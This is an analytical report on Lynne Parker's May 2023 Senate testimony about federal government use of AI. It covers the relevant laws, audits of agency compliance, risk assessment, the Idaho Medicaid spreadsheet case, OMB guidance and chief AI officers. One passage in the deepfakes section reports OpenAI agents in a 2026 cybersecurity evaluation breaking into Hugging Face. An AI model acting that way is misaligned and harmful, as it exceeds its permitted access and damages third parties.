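# Lynne Parker's testimony at the Senate hearing "Artificial Intelligence in Government", May 16, 2023

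## The hearing, the witness and the laws already in force

On May 16, 2023, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (HSGAC), which oversees the management of federal agencies, held a hearing called "Artificial Intelligence in Government." One of the five witnesses was Lynne Parker, a roboticist at the University of Tennessee and the first director of the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO). The office is part of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and coordinates federal work on AI research, education and workforce. Parker's written statement, *Testimony of Lynne E. Parker* (2023), makes ten recommendations about how agencies should use AI and who should be accountable for it.

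Agencies already used AI widely by then. Parker's examples include chatbots, routine paperwork, hurricane forecasts, maps of the nation's forests and the scheduling of repairs. Under a December 2020 executive order, most agencies must list these applications, called "AI use cases," in an annual use case inventory and publish it where possible.

### The hearing

Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who then chaired HSGAC, had planned a series of hearings on AI, and this was the second. The first, on March 8, dealt with the technology's promise and risks in general. In *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery*, Peters (2023) turned to the government's own use of AI and gave two examples of failures. An algorithm that the Internal Revenue Service used to choose whom to audit had erroneously picked out Black taxpayers more often than white ones. At least a dozen states had used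 algorithms to decide who qualified for disability benefits, and thousands of people lost support as a result, with little chance to find out why or to appeal.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified the same day to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, where much of the discussion was about licensing AI developers and setting up a new agency to do it. The HSGAC hearing had the narrower subject of government as a buyer and user of AI. The law firm Gibson Dunn, whose *Oversight of AI* (2023) summarizes both hearings, found general agreement at HSGAC that Congress should set rules for agencies. But Rand Paul of Kentucky, the committee's senior Republican, feared that agencies would use AI to watch citizens and censor speech, and called it "a mistake to concentrate on the technology and not the concentration of power."

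The witnesses disagreed in similar ways. Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho had helped bring a class action for people with disabilities who lost Medicaid money through a flawed state system, and argued that people cannot contest a decision made by software they are not allowed to inspect. Taka Ariga, chief data scientist at the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, argued for auditing agencies' AI. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, wanted the government to hire technical staff and to use AI to help federal workers rather than replace them. Jacob Siegel, a writer, warned that official use of AI to suppress speech was the gravest danger, but did not want the United States to give up on AI and leave the field to China. Parker took the most administrative position of the five, arguing that agencies should adopt more AI, provided that they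 assess the risk of each use and put a qualified official in charge.

### Parker's career

Parker earned a doctorate in computer science at MIT, worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and then taught for more than twenty years at the University of Tennessee, according to FedScoop's *White House Deputy CTO and National AI Director Lynne Parker*. In 2015 and 2016 she ran the National Science Foundation's division for information and intelligent systems. She moved to OSTP in 2018 and stayed for four years, under Presidents Trump and Biden. She was assistant director for AI, became deputy US chief technology officer in November 2019, and led the NAIIO from its launch in January 2021. She left in August 2022 and returned to Tennessee, where she directed the university's statewide AI initiative. Her post at the NAIIO was still vacant on the day of the hearing, according to the Nashua Telegraph's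 *Hassan questions artificial intelligence leaders on the government's role* (2023).

Three of the four measures described below date from a single month around the end of 2020, when Parker was deputy chief technology officer, and she was still at OSTP when their most important deadlines passed. Her inside knowledge of the laws gives her account of the delays some authority, but it also means she was not an outside critic, as Eppink and Siegel were.

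In December 2024, Axios reported that Trump had picked Parker as counselor to OSTP's next director and as executive director of the president's council of science advisers. According to MeriTalk's *Lynne Parker Departs White House OSTP*, she returned to government in January 2025, served as OSTP's principal deputy director, and left that August, saying she was going back to retirement.

### Four measures and their deadlines

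Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed on December 3, 2020, set nine principles for agencies' use of AI (Federal Register, 2020). Some are general, such as that AI must be lawful, accurate and secure. Others are more specific. An agency should look for uses whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks," test its systems regularly, and be able to switch off any that don't work as intended. The order relied on the inventory for enforcement. While compiling it, an agency had to check its existing AI systems against the order, and it then had 120 days to plan how to fix or retire any that did not comply.

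The order did not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or the independent regulatory agencies, and it exempted national security systems, AI research and AI built into common commercial products such as word processors. Even a complete set of inventories would therefore cover only part of the federal government's AI.

The AI in Government Act of 2020 followed on December 27. It mainly required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management instructions to agencies, to send every agency head a memorandum with guidance on buying and using AI. The House-passed bill, reproduced in the Congressional Record (2020), gave OMB 270 days and told it to work with the director of OSTP. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) puts the deadline at October 2021. Under the act (U.S. Congress, 2020), agencies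 then had 180 days to post either a plan for following the memorandum or a written statement that they neither used AI nor expected to. The 180 days began when OMB issued the memorandum, so agencies had no deadline to meet while OMB was late.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 is mostly about research, education and workforce. It led to the NAIIO and a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared supply of computing power, data and tools for researchers and students. It also led to the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary method for finding and managing the risks of an AI system.

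The Advancing American AI Act became law two years later, on December 23, 2022. It obliged OMB to require the inventories for five years, which made them harder to undo than under an executive order that a president can revoke. The law, in Title 40 of the U.S. Code, also requires OMB to consider the 2020 order's principles when writing the memorandum it already owed. By the time of the hearing, the inventory deadline had passed, as had the March 2023 deadline for OMB's first briefing to congressional committees on safeguards in AI contracts.

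| Measure | Who had to do what, and by when | State in May 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 13960 (December 3, 2020) | Agencies: name a responsible official within 30 days; compile an inventory within 180 days of receiving instructions, then yearly. OMB: post a roadmap of planned AI policy within 180 days | Twenty departments and agencies had catalogued their use cases. Lawrence and colleagues had counted the roadmap as unfulfilled in November 2022 |
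| AI in Government Act (December 27, 2020) | OMB: guidance memorandum by October 2021. Office of Personnel Management (OPM): a federal job category for AI, and an estimate of staffing needs, by July 2022. General Services Administration (GSA): run an AI Center of Excellence | The GSA center existed. OMB had promised a draft for that summer. OPM had not finished the job category |
| National AI Initiative Act (January 1, 2021) | OSTP: house the NAIIO. NIST: write the risk framework. Task force: plan the NAIRR | The NAIIO had no director. NIST published the framework on January 26, 2023, and the task force reported the same month |
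| Advancing American AI Act (December 23, 2022) | OMB: require inventories by February 21, 2023; choose four new AI uses by September 19 and start piloting them by December 23. Department of Homeland Security: policies on buying and using AI by June 21 | Inventories under way, as above. The other deadlines in this row were still to come |

The government was doing reasonably well on the research duties but not on the management duties. OMB's memorandum was about a year and a half late. The White House had announced only on May 4, twelve days before the hearing, that a draft would come out for public comment in the summer. Parker wrote that she was "heartened" by the news, and in the same passage blamed the lack of overarching guidance for slowing agencies down.

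### The Stanford audit

The best evidence on how agencies had carried out these duties came from *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, an audit by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, who testified beside Parker. They published it as a Stanford HAI white paper on December 20, 2022, and as a conference paper the following August. The audit covers two of the four measures above, Executive Order 13960 and the AI in Government Act, and a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI. It leaves out the National AI Initiative Act, which an advisory committee was already responsible for tracking, and the Advancing American AI Act, which became law three days after the white paper appeared.

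Lawrence and colleagues broke the three texts into 45 separate requirements and searched public sources for evidence that someone had met each one, mostly between late October and mid-November 2022. Where a requirement was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt. They could confirm 27 percent as implemented and 16 percent as not implemented. For the remaining 58 percent they could not tell. (Those shares correspond to 12, 7 and 26 requirements. The conference paper gives the first count as 11, which does not add up, and its summary table has the "implemented" and "not implemented" headings the wrong way round.)

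The AI in Government Act had the worst implementation record. Two thirds of its requirements had not been met, including all four with deadlines, and the GSA center was the one clear success. For Executive Order 13960, 13 percent of the requirements were confirmed as done and 13 percent as not done, while the status of the other 75 percent could not be determined.

They checked the inventories separately. They started from an official list of 278 federal agencies and removed the exempt ones, which left 220. For each, they tried the web address where the inventory was supposed to be, a general web search, a search of the agency's own site, and the government's library at AI.gov. The federal Chief Information Officers Council had been late with its instructions to agencies. The order gave it 60 days to write them, until early February 2021, but it released them that fall. Agencies were then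 supposed to publish by March 2022. Eight months after that deadline, 168 of the 220 had no inventory of their own and no entries in a parent department's.

That is a failure rate of 76 percent, but the rate depends heavily on what counts as an agency. Many of the 220 are small offices inside larger departments, and some surely had no AI to report. The rate was 62 percent among agencies with more than 400 employees and 57 percent among large parent agencies alone. It was lowest, at 47 percent, among agencies that an earlier study had found to be using machine learning, so nearly half of the agencies with known AI uses had published nothing about them. The Department of Housing and Urban Development did post an inventory, but it listed no use cases, although the earlier study had found some.

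The audit relied on public documents, so the 58 percent of requirements in the "unknown" group may include much work that agencies did but never announced. The list of covered agencies was partly guesswork, because neither the order nor the instructions explained how departments and their sub-agencies should divide the reporting. They also did not say whether an agency with no AI had to file anything, which the AI in Government Act had made clear for its own compliance plans. These limits do not excuse the poor inventory result, because agencies were required to publish their inventories, and one that a determined searcher cannot find does little more to meet that requirement than having no inventory at all.

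Parker described agencies' compliance with the same duty more favorably. She wrote that "many federal agencies have now complied" and counted twenty departments and agencies with catalogued use cases as of May 10, 2023. The audit had found 17 inventories among 78 parent agencies in November 2022. The two counts may not use the same units, but if they are roughly comparable, the total had risen by about three in six months.

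Lawrence and colleagues blamed the poor record on vague mandates and on agencies' lack of expertise, staff and committed leaders. They asked for clearer instructions, more money for technical hiring, and senior officials who would take the requirements seriously. Parker's list includes many of the same points.

### The ten recommendations

In seven of her recommendations, Parker asks Congress to act. In two others, numbers 2 and 8 in her numbering, she asks OMB and OPM to finish overdue work required by the AI in Government Act. Number 6 is for a council that number 5 would create.

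For Congress:

- (1) Require agencies to use the NIST AI Risk Management Framework for all their AI use cases.
- (3) Require every agency to publish an AI strategic plan and keep it up to date.
- (4) Direct every agency to hire a Chief AI Officer, who answers for its AI strategy and its use of AI, and to give that officer resources.
- (5) Create a Chief AI Officers Council, with OMB and the NAIIO as joint leaders, to coordinate agencies' use of AI.
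- (7) Give agencies AI innovation funds as part of their annual budgets.
- (9) Direct the development of a standard description of AI jobs and the skills they need, modeled on an existing one for cybersecurity.
- (10) Authorize and fund the NAIRR.

For OMB:

- (2) Give priority and enough resources to the government-wide guidance on AI, and make it practical for agencies with very different uses.

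For OPM:

- (8) Complete the occupational series for AI, a federal job category with its own code and qualifications.

For the proposed council:

- (6) Search the use case inventories for common applications and pick out dozens of key agency processes that AI could transform.

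## Judging each federal use of AI by its risk

Parker's first recommendation was that agencies assess the risk of each AI use case separately and add controls wherever the risk was more than insignificant. She had found a wide variety of uses in the use case inventories, and a chatbot, a hurricane forecast and a program that controls entry to a secure building raise different concerns. Many federal uses, Parker wrote, do not directly affect anyone's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. Applying the strict rules needed for dangerous uses to these harmless ones would waste effort.

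Parker thought agencies could do the assessment immediately because the NIST AI Risk Management Framework had been available since January 2023. She asked Congress to require them to use it when they design, develop, buy, use and manage AI. Further controls could wait until OMB issued its guidance.

The framework divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** the agency decides who answers for AI risks, writes its policies and trains its staff. This applies to all its systems.
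- **Map:** for one system, staff write down its purpose, the people it affects and the ways it could go wrong. They may conclude that the agency shouldn't build it.
- **Measure:** staff test the system for accuracy, reliability, bias, security and similar properties.
- **Manage:** officials rank the risks, decide which to fix or accept, and keep watching the system once it is running. They can also switch it off.

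NIST deliberately set no level of acceptable risk in its AI Risk Management Framework. Two agencies could follow the same steps with the same software and reach opposite decisions, so requiring the framework would standardize the procedure more than the results.

Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada asked how the framework related to the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which OSTP published in October 2022. The Blueprint sets out five protections: safe and effective systems, no algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. According to Akin Gump's *Summary of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing* (2023), Parker answered that the framework applies to any use of AI, while the Blueprint covers uses that may harm civil rights or privacy. An agency should apply the framework first and consult the Blueprint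 if it finds a high risk. This order is sensible, but both documents were voluntary, so even a system that an agency found to be high-risk would face no binding rule.

### Tree maps and a Medicaid spreadsheet

Peters cited the Forest Service's classification of tree canopies as an example of a low-risk use and asked whether requirements for testing, auditing and buying AI should differ by system. According to Akin Gump's summary, Parker replied that agencies should evaluate risk case by case and that simple uses should not face onerous rules.

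One of the service's listed tools, TreeMap 2016, is a tree-level model of the forests of the lower 48 states, according to Forest Policy Pub's *GAO Report on Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. To map its risks, staff would ask who relies on it and for what. To measure them, they could compare its estimates with trees that foresters have counted on the ground. If planners use the model to estimate timber, a mistake costs money, and publishing the error rate may be enough. But if officials used the same model to decide which towns to protect first from wildfire, a mistake could kill people, and they would need a new assessment because the risk depends on the use as well as the software.

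The Idaho case is much harder. *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (Eppink, 2023) describes how the state set annual budgets for the care of people with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Assessors filled in two questionnaires about each person and entered the results in a Microsoft Excel spreadsheet, where formulas in hidden cells calculated the presumed maximum dollar amount for that person's care over the coming year.

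In 2012 some of these budgets fell sharply. One man's dropped from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's assessor noted that he would lose skills and independence with fewer services. Another client, Christie Mathwig, lost 21 percent of her budget and the round-the-clock help she needed to survive. When Eppink asked how the state had calculated the figures, its lawyers called the method a "trade secret." Thirteen people sued, and the case grew into a class action for about 4,000 people, by the ACLU's count.

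The department soon handed over the spreadsheet under a court order. A state employee had used statistical software to predict people's future spending from their assessments and past spending, and had turned the predictions into formulas. The budgets fell after the department ran the model again. More than two thirds of the records behind the model were wrong, mismatched, incomplete or not believable, and one of the state's most populous regions was underrepresented. Department staff had written one of the questionnaires themselves and never validated it.

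The court ruled in 2016 that the system violated due process. It found that the formulas would never produce an adequate budget for about 15 percent of people. Human reviewers raised more than 60 percent of the budgets they looked at, but they had no written criteria. Many people would also have needed a skilled advocate to get through an appeal.

Most of these failures are the kind the NIST method should catch. Mapping would have shown that a low budget could force someone out of their home. Measuring should have exposed the bad records and the missing region. The governance function would have required someone to be able to explain the formulas. Instead, the officials Eppink's team questioned each pointed to someone else. Human review, a standard safeguard for managing risk, was already in place but did not work.

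All this assumes that Idaho would have done the assessment honestly. It might not have had to do one, because Parker's recommendation covers federal agencies, and the spreadsheet belonged to a state agency spending partly federal money. The requirement would not have covered the best-documented failure discussed at the hearing unless the federal Medicaid agency had extended it to the states.

### Whether the spreadsheet counts as AI

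Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked how to define the technology that Congress might regulate. According to Akin Gump's summary, Parker described AI as systems, typically driven by data, that learn and change their behavior over time and do tasks that people used to attribute to human intelligence.

The Idaho spreadsheet meets only part of this definition. Its formulas came from data, and setting a care budget is a task for human judgment. But the spreadsheet did not learn, because it gave the same output for the same answers until an employee ran the statistics again and typed in new formulas. If that update counted as learning, almost any statistical table that an office revises would be AI. A strict reading would also exclude many modern systems, because developers often train a model once and leave it unchanged while people use it. Parker was answering a question on the spot, and "typically"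 leaves some room, but the definition would not work well in a statute.

Eppink thought rules should depend on the harm software causes, regardless of its complexity. Ho said the definition of AI could be based on what the software can do, while regulation should focus on particular uses.

OMB later settled most of the problem. In its 2024 guidance, it told agencies that no system is too simple to count as AI, whatever the type of model or the amount of training data, but it excluded systems that follow only rules written by people. A spreadsheet with formulas fitted to past spending would probably be covered, while one with formulas an official made up would not, though someone who loses care because of either spreadsheet may see little difference between them.

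### Enforceable rights and government power

Eppink wanted people to have enforceable rights, which risk assessment alone does not give them. He thought federal agencies, such as the one that runs Medicaid, should write and enforce binding rules for automated systems in their programs. The people a system evaluates should help design and test it. They should also get notice, a chance to opt out or have an informed person review the result, and the right to sue as a last resort. They and the public should have the same information as the government about the data, the algorithm and the test results, even if a contractor claims trade secrets.

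As evidence for binding rules, he described how much time and money a lawsuit had taken without them. His side spent over $40,000 on experts and more than 2,000 hours of lawyers' and paralegals' time just to reach a settlement, and the case was still going after eleven years. Idaho had chosen a new questionnaire from a private publisher, but the publisher pulled out rather than risk letting Medicaid recipients see a manual it sold for $130.

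Parker's written statement has no direct answer to this. She wanted extra governance for riskier uses and said repeatedly that agencies must protect civil rights, but her proposal gave the people affected no power to start or challenge an assessment. It would work best for an agency that wants to avoid mistakes, but Eppink had spent a decade fighting an agency that defended its mistakes.

Outside audits could narrow the gap. Ariga (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, presented an accountability framework that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had published in 2021, with questions and procedures for auditing governance, data, performance and monitoring. People outside an agency could use it to check the agency's assessment. But experts GAO consulted had warned that agencies often lack key information about AI they buy from companies, which was also the problem with the Idaho questionnaires.

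Paul and Siegel objected on other grounds. In his office's *Dr. Paul Warns of Threat to Freedom of Thought and Expression* (2023), Paul accused several agencies of funding automated tools to detect "disinformation" and stifle debate about masks, natural immunity and the origins of COVID. Siegel, in testimony adapted as The American Mind's *Black-Boxing Democracy*, drew on his military service in Afghanistan, where the army had built huge databases and predictive systems while losing sight of what it was trying to achieve. He feared that officials at home would likewise hand political judgments to machines and use them to censor speech before anyone noticed.

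This is a serious problem for any method based on risk. A censorship tool can be accurate, secure and reliable, and do exactly what its owners want. The harm comes from its purpose, and under Parker's scheme the agency that chose the purpose would also judge the risk. The safeguards in her testimony are civil-liberties conditions and public inventories. According to Akin Gump's summary, when Ossoff asked about software that predicts individuals' behavior and could be used to justify surveillance, she suggested setting up a planned advisory subcommittee on AI and law enforcement. None of these measures would forbid an abuse, though they might expose it.

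### OMB's guidance

In her second recommendation, Parker asked OMB for practical guidance that would also encourage agencies to adopt AI responsibly. The draft was promised for the summer of 2023 but had not appeared by September 14, when Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired a House subcommittee on government technology, complained that OMB was more than two years late, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The delay was actually slightly under two years. OMB published the draft on November 1, two days after President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. The order directed OMB to draw its minimum safeguards, where appropriate, from both the NIST framework and the Blueprint, which Parker had recommended using together.

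The final memorandum, M-24-10, came out on March 28, 2024. It kept Parker's basic idea of judging AI by its use and added the binding safeguards that the NIST framework lacks. An agency that could not apply these safeguards to a risky system in time had to stop using the system or obtain an extension or waiver.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and ordered a revision of the memo. OMB replaced the memo on April 3 with M-25-21, which Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* says gives similar guidance. The two memos differ mainly in what an agency must do for the people affected.

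| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk category | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | One category, "high-impact" AI |
| Before use | Impact assessment, realistic testing, independent evaluation | Testing and an impact assessment that includes an independent review |
| During use | Monitoring, staff training, human oversight | Much the same |
| For people affected | Notice of adverse decisions, human review, an opt-out where practicable, consultation with affected communities, checks for discrimination | Human review and appeal where appropriate, feedback from users and the public |
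| Deadline for the safeguards | December 1, 2024, with extensions possible | April 3, 2026 |

Both memos apply the same basic test. According to *Accelerating Federal AI* (Jordan, 2025), the 2025 version treats AI as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions that can materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to critical services. Agencies have some freedom in applying this test, because an official could argue that a score merely informs a human decision, even if staff almost always follow it.

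A federal system like Idaho's would very probably fall under both memos. The 2024 memo, M-24-10, would have helped its clients more, because M-25-21 dropped the separate duty to tell people about an adverse decision in which AI played a part. A right to appeal is much less useful to people who don't know a decision was automated, and Eppink's clients didn't know at first. M-24-10 also addressed part of Paul's concern by presuming that AI used to block or limit protected speech was rights-impacting. This put safeguards on such uses, but Paul and Siegel wanted to restrict the uses themselves.

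The Federation of American Scientists calls the 2025 memo's model more flexible and agency-driven. The federation had earlier found that agencies and vendors struggled to tell when in a purchase to assess the risks. On that point, the guidance was still less practical than Parker had asked for.

By April 2025 Parker was back at OSTP, which worked closely with OMB on the new memo and a companion on buying AI. She praised them as "much needed guidance" that would remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*. In 2023 she had blamed slow adoption on a lack of guidance. In the White House (2025) announcement of the memos, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. The two complaints are compatible, but the emphasis had shifted from a lack of rules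 to the burden they impose.

Another memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, set conditions for buying large language models, including that the models be truthful and ideologically neutral. It left the high-impact category in place.

Parker had asked Congress to require the NIST framework for every use case, and none of these memos imposed that requirement. Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2023 to make agencies use the framework, and Peters proposed a bill on risk rules for federal AI in 2024. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

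### How complete the inventories became

An agency can only assess the uses it knows about, so Parker's method depends on good inventories. She counted twenty inventories in May 2023, which was a start, but the count doesn't measure their quality. At the September hearing, Mace cited the Stanford audit's finding that the Department of Homeland Security had left out an important facial recognition program, the kind of use that most needs a risk assessment.

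GAO published a fuller review in December 2023, covering 23 large agencies but not the Defense Department. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI in total, and three reported none. Only five of the twenty gave complete information about every use. The other fifteen left gaps or made errors, such as not stating whether a system was still in planning or already running.

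In December 2024, 37 agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI and classified 227 of them as affecting rights or safety. GAO later found that the total at 11 agencies had risen from 571 uses in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Some of that increase probably came from better reporting rather than from agencies adopting more AI.

The 227 are about one in eight, which supports Parker's claim that many federal uses don't directly affect anyone's rights. But the agencies classified the systems themselves and had a reason to keep the number low, since each system in the risky category meant more work for them.

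### Deepfakes, nuclear weapons and insider threats

Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked about deepfakes, citing a fake video in which Ukraine's president seemed to tell his soldiers to surrender. Parker suggested watermarks that would let people trace where an image or video came from, according to Manchester Ink Link's *D.C. Homeland Security committee Q&A with Sen. Hassan*. Watermarks help mainly when the maker of a video cooperates, which a hostile state would have no reason to do. Ossoff asked which government functions should be off limits to AI, and Parker named launching nuclear weapons, according to Akin Gump's summary. He also asked whether AI systems inside agencies could themselves become insider threats, leaking information or breaking into government networks. Parker said she did not think systems with that ability existed yet. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part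 in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by the evaluator METR. Although the target was a private company, an agency assessing an AI agent today has to treat a break-in as a real possibility.

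## Chief AI officers, agency plans and a council to coordinate them

OMB could write rules for the whole government, but each agency would need someone to apply them and a way to work with other agencies on shared problems. Parker wrote that no existing body was responsible for leading this work. The NAIIO dealt with research, education and workforce. GSA, which handles buildings, purchasing and technology for other agencies, helped them adopt AI through its AI Center of Excellence and a community of practice. Congress had not told either one to lead other agencies in using and governing AI day to day. Parker's recommendations 3 to 7 would fill that gap.

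### Parker's plan

Parker wanted every agency, department and bureau to publish an AI strategy covering its research as well as its everyday use of AI. Many agencies already had one. She wanted all of them to revise their strategies regularly, perhaps every three years, because the technology changes quickly.

Parker wanted each agency to have a Chief AI Officer who would oversee its AI strategy and coordinate how it designs, buys and uses AI. Executive Order 13960 already required a "responsible AI official," but she wanted the post to have resources and a broader job. For flexibility, she would let an agency give the title to its chief data, information or technology officer, though she warned that running AI takes different expertise from running IT or data. At the Judiciary hearing the same day, IBM's Christina Montgomery said companies should designate a lead official for AI ethics and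 set up an ethics board, according to Akin Gump (2023).

The officers and GSA's AI staff would meet in a Chief AI Officers Council. The council would keep the government-wide guidance up to date, help agencies follow it and oversee the yearly inventories. Parker wanted OMB and the NAIIO to lead the council together. OMB already oversaw agencies' performance, purchasing, finances and information technology, while the NAIIO could contribute technical knowledge and contacts with outside experts.

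The council would also search the inventories for the dozens of processes that AI could transform, so that agencies could learn from each other. For example, ten agencies that each run a chatbot for routine questions could share a design and its test results. Parker linked this idea to a 2021 executive order on improving public services. She did not suggest an amount for the innovation funds or say what the money should buy.

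### A vacant office and a part-time job

Senator Hassan first asked about the vacant NAIIO director position. Parker replied that having a director in place was imperative, according to the Nashua Telegraph. In her closing answer, she named leadership as the first priority, according to a paraphrase in Akin Gump's summary of the HSGAC hearing.

The vacancy was awkward for her plan because the council would have started without one of its two leaders. OMB could have run the council alone, but it was already late with the guidance the council was supposed to maintain. The White House had also left the top job at the NAIIO empty for nine months, even though the office was firmly established in law. Chief AI Officer posts created by law could have gone unfilled too.

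Another difficulty was that Parker would let officers hold two posts. A chief information officer already has computer systems to run and secure, and may have little time left for AI. An agency could comply just by adding "chief AI officer" to an existing official's title. Jules Polonetsky, the head of the Future of Privacy Forum and a former chief privacy officer at DoubleClick and AOL, later told Axios (2024) that unless the new officers had real power, "they can just be for show."

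At the hearing, Ho supported chief AI officers and put more stress on their authority. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, Ho (2023) asked Congress to empower them on the model of the Evidence Act, which required agencies to appoint officials responsible for data and evaluation. He wanted the AI officers to ensure that their agencies' senior leaders pushed responsible AI forward, and he said the White House also had to be properly staffed.

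Ho argued that leadership was lacking, citing his audit's finding that 88 percent of agencies had failed to submit AI plans required under a 2019 executive order. Those plans mainly concerned how agencies would regulate other people's AI, so the failure to submit them is only indirect evidence of how agencies managed their own. Still, it suggests that an order to every agency achieves little if no senior official is accountable for carrying it out.

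### What the White House required

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 adopted much of Parker's structure, and OMB filled in the details in its March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10. Agencies had until May 27, 2024 to name a Chief AI Officer. In the 24 largest departments and agencies, listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, the officer had to be a senior executive or equivalent. These agencies also had to set up an AI governance board chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official, which gave the officer regular access to someone with authority over the whole agency.

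The order made OMB's director the chair of the council and OSTP's director the vice chair. This was close to the joint leadership Parker had proposed, but the council could start work even if the NAIIO had no director.

As Brookings points out, Trump's revocation of the order did not undo what agencies had already done under it, and M-24-10 stayed in force until M-25-21 replaced it. OMB director Vought (2025) linked the new memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, to Trump's aim of "global AI dominance" but kept the main posts and bodies. According to MeriTalk, the chief AI officers' job was now to "champion their agency's AI goals."

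| Parker's proposal | Order 14110 and M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public AI strategy for every agency, department and bureau, updated about every three years | The 24 largest agencies, by late March 2025 | The 24 largest agencies, by the end of September 2025 |
| Chief AI Officer with resources, who may hold a second post | Every covered agency; second post allowed if the officer has significant AI expertise | Agencies keep their officer or name one within 60 days |
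| Council led by OMB and the NAIIO | OMB's director in the chair, OSTP's director as vice chair | OMB in charge; the council expires after five years unless OMB extends it |
| Innovation funds in annual budgets | No dedicated fund | No dedicated fund |

Both memos also let the Chief AI Officer waive safeguards for a risky system, with a written explanation. The same person has to encourage the agency to use AI and decide when it may skip a safeguard. An officer who is also chief information officer may be waiving safeguards for a system their own staff bought. Parker's plan had the same weakness, since it put one official in charge of both adoption and responsible use.

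### The agency strategies

OMB replaced M-24-10 with a new memo six days after the deadline for the first strategies, and gave agencies another six months. Smaller agencies did not have to write a strategy under either memo, so the requirement was much narrower than what Parker proposed.

GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* describes several of the results. The Agriculture Department's first strategy covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which have now ended. Parker's reason for wanting regular updates applies here, because a two-year plan soon needs replacing.

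GSA's strategy begins with low-risk services that many employees can use, then connects AI to particular programs, and finally builds it into the agency's main systems and high-impact applications. This resembles Parker's advice to match controls to risk, and it gives staff experience before they attempt harder uses. The Interior Department's strategy is more general, at least in the passage GovCIO Media quotes, which could apply to almost any agency: AI will "generate insights, automate business processes and operations, and improve decision-making." A strategy is more useful for accountability if outsiders can later check whether the agency did what it planned.

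### The AI LEAD Act

In July 2023, two months after the hearing, Peters and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would have written the officers, the agency strategies and the council into law. HSGAC approved the bill, but the full Senate did not pass it. Peters included the officers and the council again in his 2024 bill on risk rules for federal AI, and both bills lapsed with that Congress. (Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced another "AI LEAD Act" in 2025, but that one is about AI companies' liability for harmful products.)

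Parker had wanted Congress to create the posts, but a president and OMB created them instead. GovCIO Media's October 2026 account still traces them to the 2023 order and the 2025 memo, and mentions no statute. Their survival under a new president suggests that both parties find them useful. But an OMB director could abolish them with another memo, whereas the officials Ho took as his model hold posts backed by law. The council will expire around the middle of 2030 if OMB does nothing.

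One argument against writing the posts into law is that AI may become such an ordinary part of government software that a separate officer makes little sense, and agencies would still have to fill the post. Supporters of the AI LEAD Act could answer that Congress can repeal it. An officer who may have to tell a department's leaders to stop using a system also needs some protection from them, and a law offers more protection than a memo.

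### Money

Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, found that about 65 percent of agencies had not specifically requested money for AI in their fiscal year 2025 budget requests. The others requested an average of $270,000 to support their Chief AI Officers, enough for perhaps one or two employees. The exception was the Defense Department, which requested $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer.

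Timing explains part of this. The White House sent the 2025 budget to Congress in March 2024, the month OMB finished M-24-10, so agencies had drafted their requests before they knew exactly what the memo would require. But the shortage continued that fall, when the Commerce Department described AI governance in its compliance plan as "broadly unfunded."

Biden's order asked the board of the Technology Modernization Fund, a central fund for upgrading agencies' computer systems, to consider giving AI projects priority for at least a year. Agencies have to apply to the fund for each project. Parker wanted AI funding to be a regular part of each agency's own budget, so that its chief AI officer could plan ahead and try out small ideas.

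*From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) found that the government had committed $7.2 billion to AI contracts in 2026, up from $355 million in 2024. That is a twentyfold rise, although the paper gives the increase as 966 percent. The contracts could eventually be worth $91.8 billion, of which the Defense Department accounted for about $90 billion. Only 28 of 441 agencies had any AI contracts.

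Neither study records an innovation fund of the kind Parker proposed. The rise in spending appears to have done little for the agencies she had in mind, since nearly all the contract money is in one department that already had a large AI budget.

### How the officers have worked out

By the end of May 2024, all 24 of the largest agencies and dozens of smaller ones had a chief AI officer, an OMB spokesperson said in Axios' *Federal agencies tap chief AI officers* (2024). Wang and colleagues checked official websites that October and found named officers at 80 of 266 agencies, or 30 percent. The share is low partly because they counted the bureaus inside each department separately. Of the 35 largest agencies, 33 had named an officer.

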